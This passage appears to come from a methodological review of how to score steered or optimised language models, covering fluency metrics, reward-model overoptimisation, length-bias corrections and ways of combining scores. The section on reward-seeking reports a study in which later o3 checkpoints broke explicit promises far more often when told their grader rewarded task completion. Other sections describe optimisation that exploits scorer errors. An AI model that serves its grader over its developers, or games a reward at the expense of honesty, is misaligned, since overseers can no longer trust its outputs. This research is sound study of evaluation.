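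The low agreement is partly due to the human ratings, which are too noisy for any automatic score to match closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for chance, was 0.39 for fluency among the crowd workers and 0.46 among experts. The result may also be worse than a CoLA classifier would achieve in English, because random corruption poorly imitates the mistakes that language models make.

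Other kinds of score also work better in some languages than in others. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, compared several with native speakers' ratings of polite rewrites in nine languages. A metric that counts the character sequences shared with a human reference barely correlated with fluency in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. XCOMET, a family of neural translation metrics, did better, but its correlations ranged from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was the best scorer in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian, while the smallest XCOMET model clearly beat the judges in Amharic and Chinese. When Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on human ratings, it became the best scorer in English but did notably worse in most other languages. They suggest this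 is because so much of Llama's original training text was English. A fluency score that works in English therefore needs to be checked again in every other language where it is used.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared perplexity and two LLM judges with human ratings on two tasks, reversing a sentence's sentiment and removing its toxicity. The table gives the Pearson correlations with human fluency ratings.

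| Score | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Toxicity, English | Toxicity, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B as judge | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Perplexity is close to useless in every column. Fine-tuning the language model on the target style barely helped in English, where the correlations became 0.14 for both tasks. GPT-4 did better on sentiment, but its correlation on toxicity was only 0.16 or 0.17. It reached 0.92 when it rated whether English sentences had the right sentiment and 0.74 when it rated whether they were free of toxicity, so it could follow the task and the rating scale, but something about fluency in these texts was harder to rate. Newer judges would probably do better than GPT-4.

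Macocco and colleagues got a much better result from a judge on text from steered, prompted and fine-tuned models. They rated about 1,200 outputs from 0 to 2, without knowing which method had produced each one, and compared their ratings with those of OLMo2-32B, an open model. The fluency ratings matched on 1,004 outputs, and differed by one point on 169 and by two points on 15. The weighted kappa was 0.62, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. On 30 outputs that they all rated, their agreement with each other averaged 0.82 across the qualities they scored, so they agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them.

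*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite a passage to trigger a chosen behaviour in a language model, reports the highest agreement between perplexity and human ratings. It measures fluency by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order. Five people rated the fluency of 80 rewritten sentences, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between low cross-entropy and high rated fluency was 0.94. Perplexity thus appears to be a nearly perfect measure of fluency in this study, uninformative in Macocco and colleagues' and almost uninformative in Mukherjee and colleagues'.

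### Does a narrow range explain the disagreement?

One possible explanation is that automatic scores can separate broken text from sound text but can't rank sound texts. Agreement would then look high when a test includes both kinds and low when nearly all the texts are sound. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The invented example below shows how strong it can be.

| Text | Average human rating (0–5) | Classifier score |
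|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| E | 4.2 | 0.93 |
| F | 4.4 | 0.97 |
| G | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| H | 4.8 | 0.95 |

Across all eight texts, the Pearson correlation is 0.99 and the rank correlation is 0.83. Among the four sound texts, E to H, they are −0.04 and 0. The same classifier would therefore look excellent in a test on all eight texts and worthless in a test on only the output of good systems.

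The texts in *ContextBench* varied widely in fluency, and people's ratings of the 80 sentences covered the whole scale from 0 to 5. Some of the methods used to write them swap one token at a time to strengthen the chosen behaviour, and one of these produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Another method asks GPT-4o for a rewrite, which is normally fluent. Mukherjee and colleagues' texts, by contrast, came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and fine-tuned BART models, most of which rarely write broken sentences.

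Logacheva and colleagues' results also fit the explanation. Their classifier agreed more closely with human judgments on systems that delete or replace single words, which leave obvious errors, than on systems built on large pre-trained models. They warn that automatic evaluation may fail to tell good models apart, which is what researchers most need it to do.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much a narrow range could explain. If a score has correlation r with human ratings over the full range, and the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, the correlation becomes

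r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Halving the spread of the ratings would lower a correlation of 0.94 only to 0.81. For it to fall to the 0.13 that Mukherjee and colleagues found for perplexity on English sentiment, the spread would have to shrink to about a twentieth, leaving the ratings almost identical. GPT-4 could reach 0.43 on such ratings only if its correlation with human ratings over the full range were about 0.99. These numbers are approximate, because the formula assumes a straight-line relation with even scatter and the 0.94 is a rank correlation. Still, a narrow range is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

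Macocco and colleagues' result is even harder to explain this way. Their texts ranged from polished prose to the word "carrots" repeated endlessly, yet the correlation between perplexity and the judge's fluency ratings was 0. The two studies contained different kinds of broken text. Swapping tokens creates unlikely word sequences, which raise perplexity, while repetition lowers it. Macocco and colleagues' fine-tuned models also wrote imaginative sentences that were fluent but hard to predict. Some of the worst text therefore scored well and some of the best scored badly, so the wide range of quality didn't produce a correlation.

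Logacheva and colleagues' adversarially trained model is a similar case for classifiers, which gave its output high scores even though most of it was broken. An automatic score separates broken text from sound text only if it is sensitive to the particular way the text is broken. Even then, it may rank the sound texts poorly.

Graham and colleagues partly allow for this by keeping only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often mean the text is repeating a word. If these values use natural logarithms, the limits correspond to a perplexity of about 20 to 8,100. They suit short rewritten passages but could be wrong for chat answers. The unsteered Ministral model that Ardoin and colleagues tested had an average perplexity of 8.12, so the lower limit would exclude much of its normal output.

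A high reported correlation is therefore relevant to a new study only if the two sets of texts have similar faults and a similar range of quality. If a study raises steering strength until the text collapses, the most useful evidence is a test of the fluency score on collapsed text from the same steering method. The correlation among sound texts matters more when comparing two methods that both produce sound prose. Fluency ratings can vary little in such a comparison. For example, the ratings of Macocco and colleagues' instruction-tuned models averaged close to the maximum of 2 even under steering.

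## What happens when outputs are optimised against the scores

Choosing responses by score favours both good responses and ones the scorer overrates, so a score that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still mislead on selected ones. The size of this overrating is easiest to calculate for best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses.

### Why selected outputs are overrated

Let each response have a score s = q + e, where q is its quality and e is the scorer's error. Suppose that across the responses to a prompt, q and e vary independently around zero, with normal (bell-shaped) distributions and standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. Responses with a score of s then have an average quality of

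E[q | s] = s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) proved a slightly more general version of this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. On average, quality and error each contribute to the score in proportion to their variance, so if they vary equally, half of a high score is error.

A scorer like this would do fairly well in a validation test, picking the better of two random responses 75% of the time. But suppose a researcher draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With σ_q = σ_e = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the kept response has an average score of 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 but an average quality of only 1.25. Selection has improved quality, but only by half as much as it has raised the score.

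Under these assumptions, quality never falls, however large n becomes, but it can fall if the scorer makes rare, very large errors. Suppose one response in 100 has a flaw that lowers its quality to −3 but raises its score to 8, above practically every ordinary response. On random pairs, the scorer's accuracy drops only from 75% to about 73.5%, so a validation test could easily miss the problem. Best-of-n, however, selects a flawed response whenever the set contains one, which happens in 15% of sets of 16 and 63% of sets of 100.

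| n | Score, ordinary errors only | Quality, ordinary errors only | Score, with the rare flaw | Quality, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.31 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6.37 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.00 | −3.00 |

With the flaw, quality peaks at about nine draws and then falls sharply, while the score keeps rising. Selection could exploit a real error in the same way, since invented details raised Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards.

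### The gold-model experiment

Tracing such a curve with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

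They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, the average of ln(p / p₀) over the optimised outputs, where p is an output's probability after optimisation and p₀ its probability before. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of all possible responses to a prompt that score below a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1), so

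KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 1.84 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward closely followed

- R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n
- R(d) = d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later declines. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score kept rising past both peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. It then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 draws, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to existing data.

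Larger proxies and more preference data gave a higher gold reward and a weaker decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Optimising a larger language model brought a smaller gain than optimising a smaller one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how hard the two methods have optimised.

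Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it helped no more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. All of them used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to people. Shared errors would raise the gold reward along with the proxy reward, so the decline in real quality could start earlier than these curves suggest.

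### What later work confirmed and revised

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. In lecture slides on human-feedback training, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

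Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model quality as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

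where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit set by K holds even for a perfect scorer. For 16 draws it is 1.92σ, slightly above the 1.77σ that a perfect scorer would achieve.

The limit set by M grows very slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and mostly adds risk. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1, ten times as many comparisons can support about ten times as many draws, but the additional improvement in quality will be small.

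Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √(ln M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the √(ln M) curve when the labels were noisy. The data firmly support slow growth but only weakly support the square root. The main limitation, as in the original experiment, is that no people rated the outputs.

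### When the judge shares the bias

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does include human ratings. Li and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer open-ended questions. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One run used scores from GRM-LLaMA-3B, a general reward model, and another used scores from PrefBERT, a much smaller model they built that compares each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

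| Model | Average length (words) | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on GRM-LLaMA-3B | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 220 | 4.13 | 3.61 |

Training against GRM-LLaMA-3B's scores more than tripled the length of the answers. By step 60, the model was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated these answers well above the untrained model's, but people rated them well below. The disagreement was largest on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. There, GPT-4 gave the trained model 4.29, level with a Qwen model ten times its size, but people gave it 2.30, a point less than the untrained model.

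The raters were four of the paper's authors, who had designed the competing reward. They didn't see the models' names, but a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. The length limit may also have lowered the ratings, because answers that reach it stop abruptly. Still, the human rating fell on all three sets of questions, and the drop is too large to dismiss. PrefBERT's advantage over the untrained model is less certain. Its published human averages for the three sets are 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6, which can't produce an overall average of 3.36.

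GPT-4 had no part in the training and, as an LLM judge, works differently from a reward model. It still failed to detect the decline because it also tends to rate longer answers higher. An evaluator therefore needs to make different errors from the model used for optimisation, and a different design doesn't guarantee that it will.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

An obvious fix for answers that grow too long is to penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response and trained four copies at each of three values of λ.

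| Measure | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But at λ = 8, the model answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while expressing slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution: suppressing one feature that the reward model overrates shifts optimisation pressure onto others. They suggest that the penalty removed hedging phrases, which lengthen responses and already lower their reward-model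 scores.

They didn't test that explanation directly, and the numbers fit it only partly. Confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the model became overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong. The four copies at λ = 8 also varied widely, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. Whatever the explanation, a researcher who checked only response length and multiple-choice accuracy would have wrongly declared the correction a success.

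In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. They applied it to the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' bias tests, each of which chose the best of 64 responses to every prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction appeared to remove nearly all of the length bias: the average correlation between length and reward over all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value.

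That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction often overshot.

| Reward model | Length–reward correlation within prompts, before | After | Win rate of corrected choices over uncorrected ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 |
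| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 |

For three of the four newer reward models, the correlation within prompts ended up stronger than before, with shorter responses tending to score higher. The selected responses became slightly worse for two of the five models, slightly better for two and no different for one. The largest loss was on the maths problems of GSM8K, where AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9% correct. An earlier projection method by some of the same researchers did better, improving the AlpacaEval choices of four reward models, but it too made AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices worse.

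The pooled correlation is misleading because a reward model can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt. If prompts that call for long answers also have high constants, length and reward will correlate across prompts even if length has no effect on how the model scores answers to the same prompt. A correction fitted to the pooled data then corrects for a length bias that doesn't exist within prompts. Anyone correcting a reward model for best-of-n should therefore measure the bias within prompts.

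Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes each response's true quality. They construct four language models with the same reward model, correction and test results. Optimisation after the correction has a different outcome for each language model, because features that are unrelated in the test set are correlated in their outputs. For example, if a model's shorter answers tend to be more overconfident, a length penalty will promote overconfidence.

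The researcher therefore has to examine outputs produced after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing a short training run or best-of-n sampling with at least two different language models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to rule out substitution.

The same limitation applies to accuracy on reward-model benchmarks, which also use fixed responses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with output quality under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. It is reasonable to choose a reward model by its benchmark score, but a high score can't show how far it is safe to optimise against that model.

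### When the model acts on what its grader rewards

In best-of-n, a response that exploits the scorer's errors turns up by chance. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to act on information about the grader, the process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

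A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers prefer. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

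| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards completion (%) | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The trend was similar for preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or leadership. The results changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and European law.

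The trend varied between evaluations, and an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have favoured the grader. The tests covered coding and honesty rather than helpfulness scores, and the tested versions lacked the safety training that released models go through. Still, the results suggest that scorer errors may matter more after extensive reinforcement learning, because the model may respond to clues about what the scorer rewards. A researcher evaluating such a model should keep any description of the scoring out of the prompts.

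### Fluency under optimisation

Optimising for helpfulness doesn't necessarily damage fluency. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian language model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from LLM judges that often wrote poor Norwegian. The judges graded overall quality, including correctness and safety, with no explicit criterion for fluency.

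Five native speakers compared the resulting model with two alternatives on 100 prompts, choosing the more fluent response in each pair. Counting ties as half a win, the model won 91.8% of its comparisons with Mistral Nemo, the judge used to train it. It also won 67.5% against a version fine-tuned on machine-translated answers. Samuel and colleagues attribute this to training the model only on its own responses. The judge could change which of those responses became more likely, but it never supplied disfluent text for the model to imitate.

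They then repeated the training with eight different judges and scored fluency automatically. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 out of 100, but all eight trained models scored between 92.1 and 94.2. Even the judge that scored 39.0 produced a model that scored 93.1. The correlation between the judges' fluency and the trained models' fluency was only 0.067, but that figure alone means little because the models' scores barely varied. The narrow range is better evidence that the judge's fluency had little effect.

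The automatic scorer started from the same base model as the trained models, so it could favour their typical phrasing. This is less worrying because the scorer agreed with the native speakers' consensus on 85.5% of the pairs where they had a preference, and it ranked the three models from the human comparison in the same order as the speakers did.

Optimising against the fluency score is riskier. The nearest example is the adversarially trained model in Logacheva and colleagues' competition, which was trained partly on sentences with very high automatic scores. The fluency classifier rated its text highly, but human readers did not. The classifier was only one of the scores involved, so the case doesn't show how much damage selecting on fluency alone would do.

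Fluency classifiers that score each sentence separately miss repetition, so a model could raise its average score by repeating a few safe sentences. Selecting text by fluency score would probably also remove unusual but correct writing. Krishna and colleagues' classifier passed 56.4% of tweets in African American English and 79.9% of other tweets. If a training set contained equal numbers of each, filtering it at those rates would cut the dialect's share to 41%. A model trained on the filtered set would probably use the dialect less, and the classifier would score its outputs as more fluent as a result.

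### Choosing an independent evaluator

Researchers should not evaluate outputs with the model that trained, filtered or selected them. A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. Let a second scorer give t = q + f, where its error f varies as much as the first scorer's error e and has correlation ρ with it. After selection on the first score, the average of f is ρ times the average of e. In the earlier example with 16 draws, the kept response had an average quality of 1.25 and an average error of 1.25, so the second scorer would report

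1.25 + ρ × 1.25.

An evaluator with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) gives the correct value of 1.25. One with half-shared errors (ρ = 0.5) gives 1.88, and the original scorer (ρ = 1) gives 2.50. Scoring more prompts doesn't reduce the excess over 1.25.

Different reward models can easily share errors. GRM-LLaMA-3B, which produced the 710-word answers, was trained on a preference collection published by the Skywork project, so any Skywork reward model trained on that collection would be a poor choice for evaluating those answers. Before using a second reward model, a researcher should check which preference data it was trained on, who or what supplied the labels, and which language model it started from. Its base model should also differ from that of the model under evaluation, since a reward model may give higher scores to text that its own base model would write.

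Documentation alone can't establish that the evaluator is independent of the first scorer. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied came from several developers, yet all of them tended to favour text resembling one Qwen model's output. If human-labelled pairs are available, the researcher can compare the evaluator's error rate on pairs the first scorer got wrong with its error rate on pairs the first scorer got right. Some difference is normal, because any scorer struggles when two responses are nearly equal in quality. A large difference on pairs where people had a clear preference means that the two models share errors.

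Choosing a steering strength needs the same care. Suppose a researcher tries ten strengths on 200 prompts and keeps the one with the highest average reward. Part of its lead will be due to chance on those prompts, and scoring it on new prompts removes that part. New prompts won't correct the error if the reward model overrates the style this strength produces, so the final comparison also needs a different scorer.

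Sometimes no independent scorer exists, for instance in a language with only one fluency classifier. The researcher can still report the optimised score as a measure of how well the optimisation worked. Evidence of quality should come from people who compare a random sample of the selected outputs with unselected outputs for the same prompts, without knowing which is which.

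## Combining the two scores into one result

A steered model has to do three things in the same response: show the intended change, serve the user's request and stay readable. Each is easy to achieve alone. The unmodified model is fluent and helpful but doesn't show the change, and a model that only repeats the target word shows the change but does nothing else. Krishna and colleagues imagine a system for imitating Shakespeare that answers every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" It would score well on style and fluency, while a system that copied its input would score well on fluency and on keeping the meaning. Only five of the 23 papers in their survey combined their scores into a single number, and two of those five used a method that can give such systems undeservedly high scores.

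### Averaging before or after combining

Suppose two systems each produce ten outputs, and each output scores 0 or 1 for being on target and 0 or 1 for fluency.

| System | Number of outputs | On target | Fluent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both systems average 0.5 on each score, so any rule that combines only the averages rates them equally. Multiplying the two scores for each output and then averaging the products gives 0 for A and 0.5 for B. This matches what a user would find, since A never produces a usable response and B does half the time.

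For a target score t and a fluency score f, the two calculations are related by

mean(t · f) = mean(t) · mean(f) + cov(t, f).

The covariance is positive if on-target outputs tend to be more fluent than the others, and negative if they tend to be less fluent. Here it is −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B. Steering often makes it negative because the responses it changes most are also the ones it is most likely to damage. Averaging each score before combining them discards the covariance.

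Krishna and colleagues built a baseline to show how much the method of combining scores matters. On the task of converting sentences between informal and formal style, it copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. They compared it with two published systems, UNMT and DLSM, using both the geometric mean of the three average scores (the cube root of their product) and the average of the products of each output's three scores.

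| System | Style accuracy | Similarity of meaning | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | Average per-output product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-or-retrieve baseline | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human references | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

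The baseline transfers no style, yet its geometric mean is slightly higher than that of either real system. Its per-output product is far lower than theirs, because copied sentences almost always have the wrong style and retrieved ones have the wrong meaning. On the Shakespeare data, the baseline's geometric mean of 51.6 beats one of the two systems, but its per-output score is again by far the lowest.

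Human ratings support the per-output measure, at least for large differences. When people judged meaning and fluency on 150 sentence pairs per system, the per-output scores were 7.3 for UNMT, 10.0 for DLSM and 41.3 for Krishna and colleagues' system. The newest system kept the wide lead it had under automatic scoring, but the order of the two older systems reversed. Their automatic scores had been about twice as high as their scores from human ratings.

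### Products and harmonic means

Steering papers mostly use a harmonic mean instead of a product. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, had an LLM judge give each response 0, 1 or 2 for the target concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An ordinary mean lets a high score hide a low one, as *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) explains, while a harmonic mean stays high only if every part is high. A fluent, relevant response without the concept has an ordinary mean of 1.33 and a harmonic mean of 0.

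With these scales, only a few results are possible. Three scores of 2 give a result of 2. If one of the scores is 1 instead, the result is 1.5; if two are, it is 1.2; and if all three are, it is 1. A judge who confuses a 0 with a 1 can therefore change the result by 1.5 points, but confusing a 1 with a 2 changes it by no more than 0.5.

A response with no zero among its three scores gets a combined score between 1 and 2, so an average of m means that between m/2 and m of the responses avoided a zero. In Wu and colleagues' results, adding a difference-of-means vector averaged 0.239, so between 12% and 24% of its responses were at least passable on all three counts. Prompting averaged 0.894, so its range is 45% to 89%. That average could come from a method that is excellent on 45% of prompts and fails the rest, or from one that is mediocre on 89%.

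When every score is pass or fail, the product and the harmonic mean are identical. They differ for graded scores: three scores of 0.9 have a harmonic mean of 0.9 but a product of 0.73. Both rules also compound the scorers' false alarms. The human references in Krishna and colleagues' test scored only 83.8, almost exactly the 83.7 expected if the style and fluency classifiers made errors independently (0.933 × 0.897 = 0.837).

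Papers that cite the same benchmark don't always compute the same number. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the harmonic mean for each generation and then averages the results, while *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) averages each score over five instructions and then takes the harmonic mean. System A in the example above would score 0 with the first method and 0.5 with the second. Papers also choose the steering strength differently. Wu and colleagues pick the best strength on half of the instructions and report results on the other half, while *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tries six strengths for most methods and reports the best average.

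Raw rewards don't fit any of these rules, because a reward model's scores have no meaningful zero. If a response has a reward of −10, multiplying by a fluency of 1 leaves −10, but multiplying by a fluency of 0.1 gives −1, so the garbled text would appear better. The reward first has to become a positive number. One option is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer the response y to the unmodified model's response y₀ to the same prompt:

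h = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)).

This h can then be combined with the target and fluency scores by taking their product or harmonic mean, provided the reward model is well calibrated on such text.

### Setting a minimum quality

Another approach sets a minimum fluency and compares methods only on how well they achieve the intended change. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used it in *Steering Without Breaking* to test four diffusion language models, which write by refining all parts of a text over many steps. They generated 200 samples at each of 20 steering strengths. Among the strengths that met the fluency requirement, they chose the one where classifiers were most confident that the text had the target attribute, such as positive sentiment. For three models, perplexity had to stay below 100. For the fourth, LLaDA, strong steering caused repetition, which lowers perplexity, so they instead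 required an LLM judge's fluency rating to be at least half the unsteered model's.

Whether a method passes can depend on which requirement applies. These results are for DREAM, one of the three models with a perplexity limit, and are averaged over tasks that steered several attributes at once.

| Method | Confidence in target (%) | Perplexity | Judge's fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30.8 | 8.6 | 3.75 |
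| Constant steering strength | 95.3 | 63.6 | 1.69 |
| Strength adapted to each step | 95.8 | 64.2 | 1.34 |
| Difference-of-means vectors | 84.7 | 11.7 | 2.23 |

All three methods pass the perplexity limit. Half of the unsteered fluency is 1.88, so under LLaDA's rule the two strongest methods would have failed on average and needed weaker settings. The difference-of-means vectors would have passed.

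Half the baseline is also a lenient requirement on a scale that starts at 1. LLaDA's unsteered rating was 3.56, so a steered rating of 1.78 was enough, although that is less than a third of the way from 1 to 3.56.

Zhou and colleagues exempted some competing methods from the perplexity limit on two models, MDLM and SEDD, because, they said, these methods produce high perplexity at any strength. Their results only partly support this. On single attributes, the exempt difference-of-means vectors averaged a perplexity of 309 on MDLM, compared with 46 without steering, but only 73 on SEDD, which is within the limit. It would be clearer to hold every method to the limit, and to list any that never meets it as having no acceptable setting, than to rank exempt methods beside the rest.

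A system can also meet a minimum average fluency when its failures all fall on the same kind of output. System A has an average fluency of 0.5, so it would pass if the minimum were half the fluency of a perfect baseline, even though none of its outputs are usable. Applying the minimum to each response avoids this, provided that failed responses count as zero in the average. The result is then the same as a per-output product with a pass-or-fail fluency score.

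### Counting the same fault twice

Products and harmonic means assume that each score measures something different. A reward model reads the whole response, so it will usually mark garbled text down before the fluency classifier does the same. Suppose that the helpfulness score is really h = u · f, where u is how useful the content is and f is fluency. Multiplying by fluency again gives

h · f = u · f².

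A response with useful content and a fluency of 0.8 then scores 0.64. Counting fluency twice matters little for text that is perfect or ruined, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, but it exaggerates the harm from small flaws. If both models give lower scores to a dialect, the combined score penalizes its speakers twice.

Human raters can avoid some of this overlap by judging one quality before they see the information needed for the next. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), raters scored 296 responses on three successive screens. They judged fluency from the response alone, then saw the instruction and judged whether the response followed it, and finally saw the target concept. They couldn't change earlier ratings. The study also left out concepts such as punctuation marks, because successful steering towards them looks the same as damaged text, and no rule for combining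 the scores can tell the two apart.

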